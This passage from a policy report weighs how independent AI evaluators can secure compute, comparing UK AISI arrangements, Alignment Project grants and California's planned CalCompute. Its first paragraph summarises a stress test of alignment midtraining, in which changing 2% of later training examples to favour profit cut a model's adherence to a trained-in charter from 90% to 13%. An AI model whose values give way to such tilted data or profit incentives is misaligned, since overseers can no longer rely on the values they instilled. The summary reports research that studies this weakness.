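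At least one grant has produced a result that developers may not welcome. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a method of giving a model values by training it on documents that describe them, before it is trained to be an assistant. Anthropic's researchers have reported good results with this method. Baines and colleagues wrote a fictional charter for choosing the crews of trading ships and trained a model on 190 million tokens about it. In tests where following the charter cost more than ignoring it, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team changed 2% of the later training examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%.

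The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving funded the study by Baines and colleagues, and neither seems to have prevented a critical conclusion. The team ran most of its experiments only once because repeating them would have taken too much time and compute. More compute would have helped, even with the team's existing funding. But the study tests a training method, not a company's product, so it doesn't show what would happen if a grant holder directly embarrassed one of the fund's backers.

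California has planned something closer to a public utility. In 2025 the state passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud that the state would fully own and host, if possible within the University of California. The consortium would have 14 members from universities, trade unions, consumer and ethics groups, and the technology field. It would have until January 2027 to report on costs, governance and how to choose users. These provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them in a state budget.

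CalCompute would be run separately from the state bodies that oversee developers under the same act. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can sue companies that break the rules. A university host would also be further from ministers than a government department would. But the act describes CalCompute as a resource for research and fair access to computing, and doesn't reserve any of it for people who test models.

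| Condition | AISI's own track on AIRR | Isambard-AI time lent by AISI | Alignment Project | CalCompute, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator chooses the question and method | Yes, within a remit set by ministers | Largely, if AISI agrees to help | Yes, within AISI's research priorities | Undecided |
| Nobody can withdraw the computing at will | Partly, since it rests on a policy promise | No | Partly, for the length of a grant | Possible, since the state would own it |
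| Terms are public and last several years | No | No | Terms last only as long as the grant | Undecided |
| Evaluator is free to publish | AISI decides | Yes, on the evidence of one study | Yes, on the evidence of one study | Undecided |

CalCompute has the most open questions, so it has the most room to meet all four conditions. The consortium could recommend reserving a share of compute for outside evaluators, making awards that last several years and banning interference with evaluators' findings in writing. Its members include people from outside the technology industry, who might ask for these measures. They would also have to persuade a legislature that has other uses for the money.
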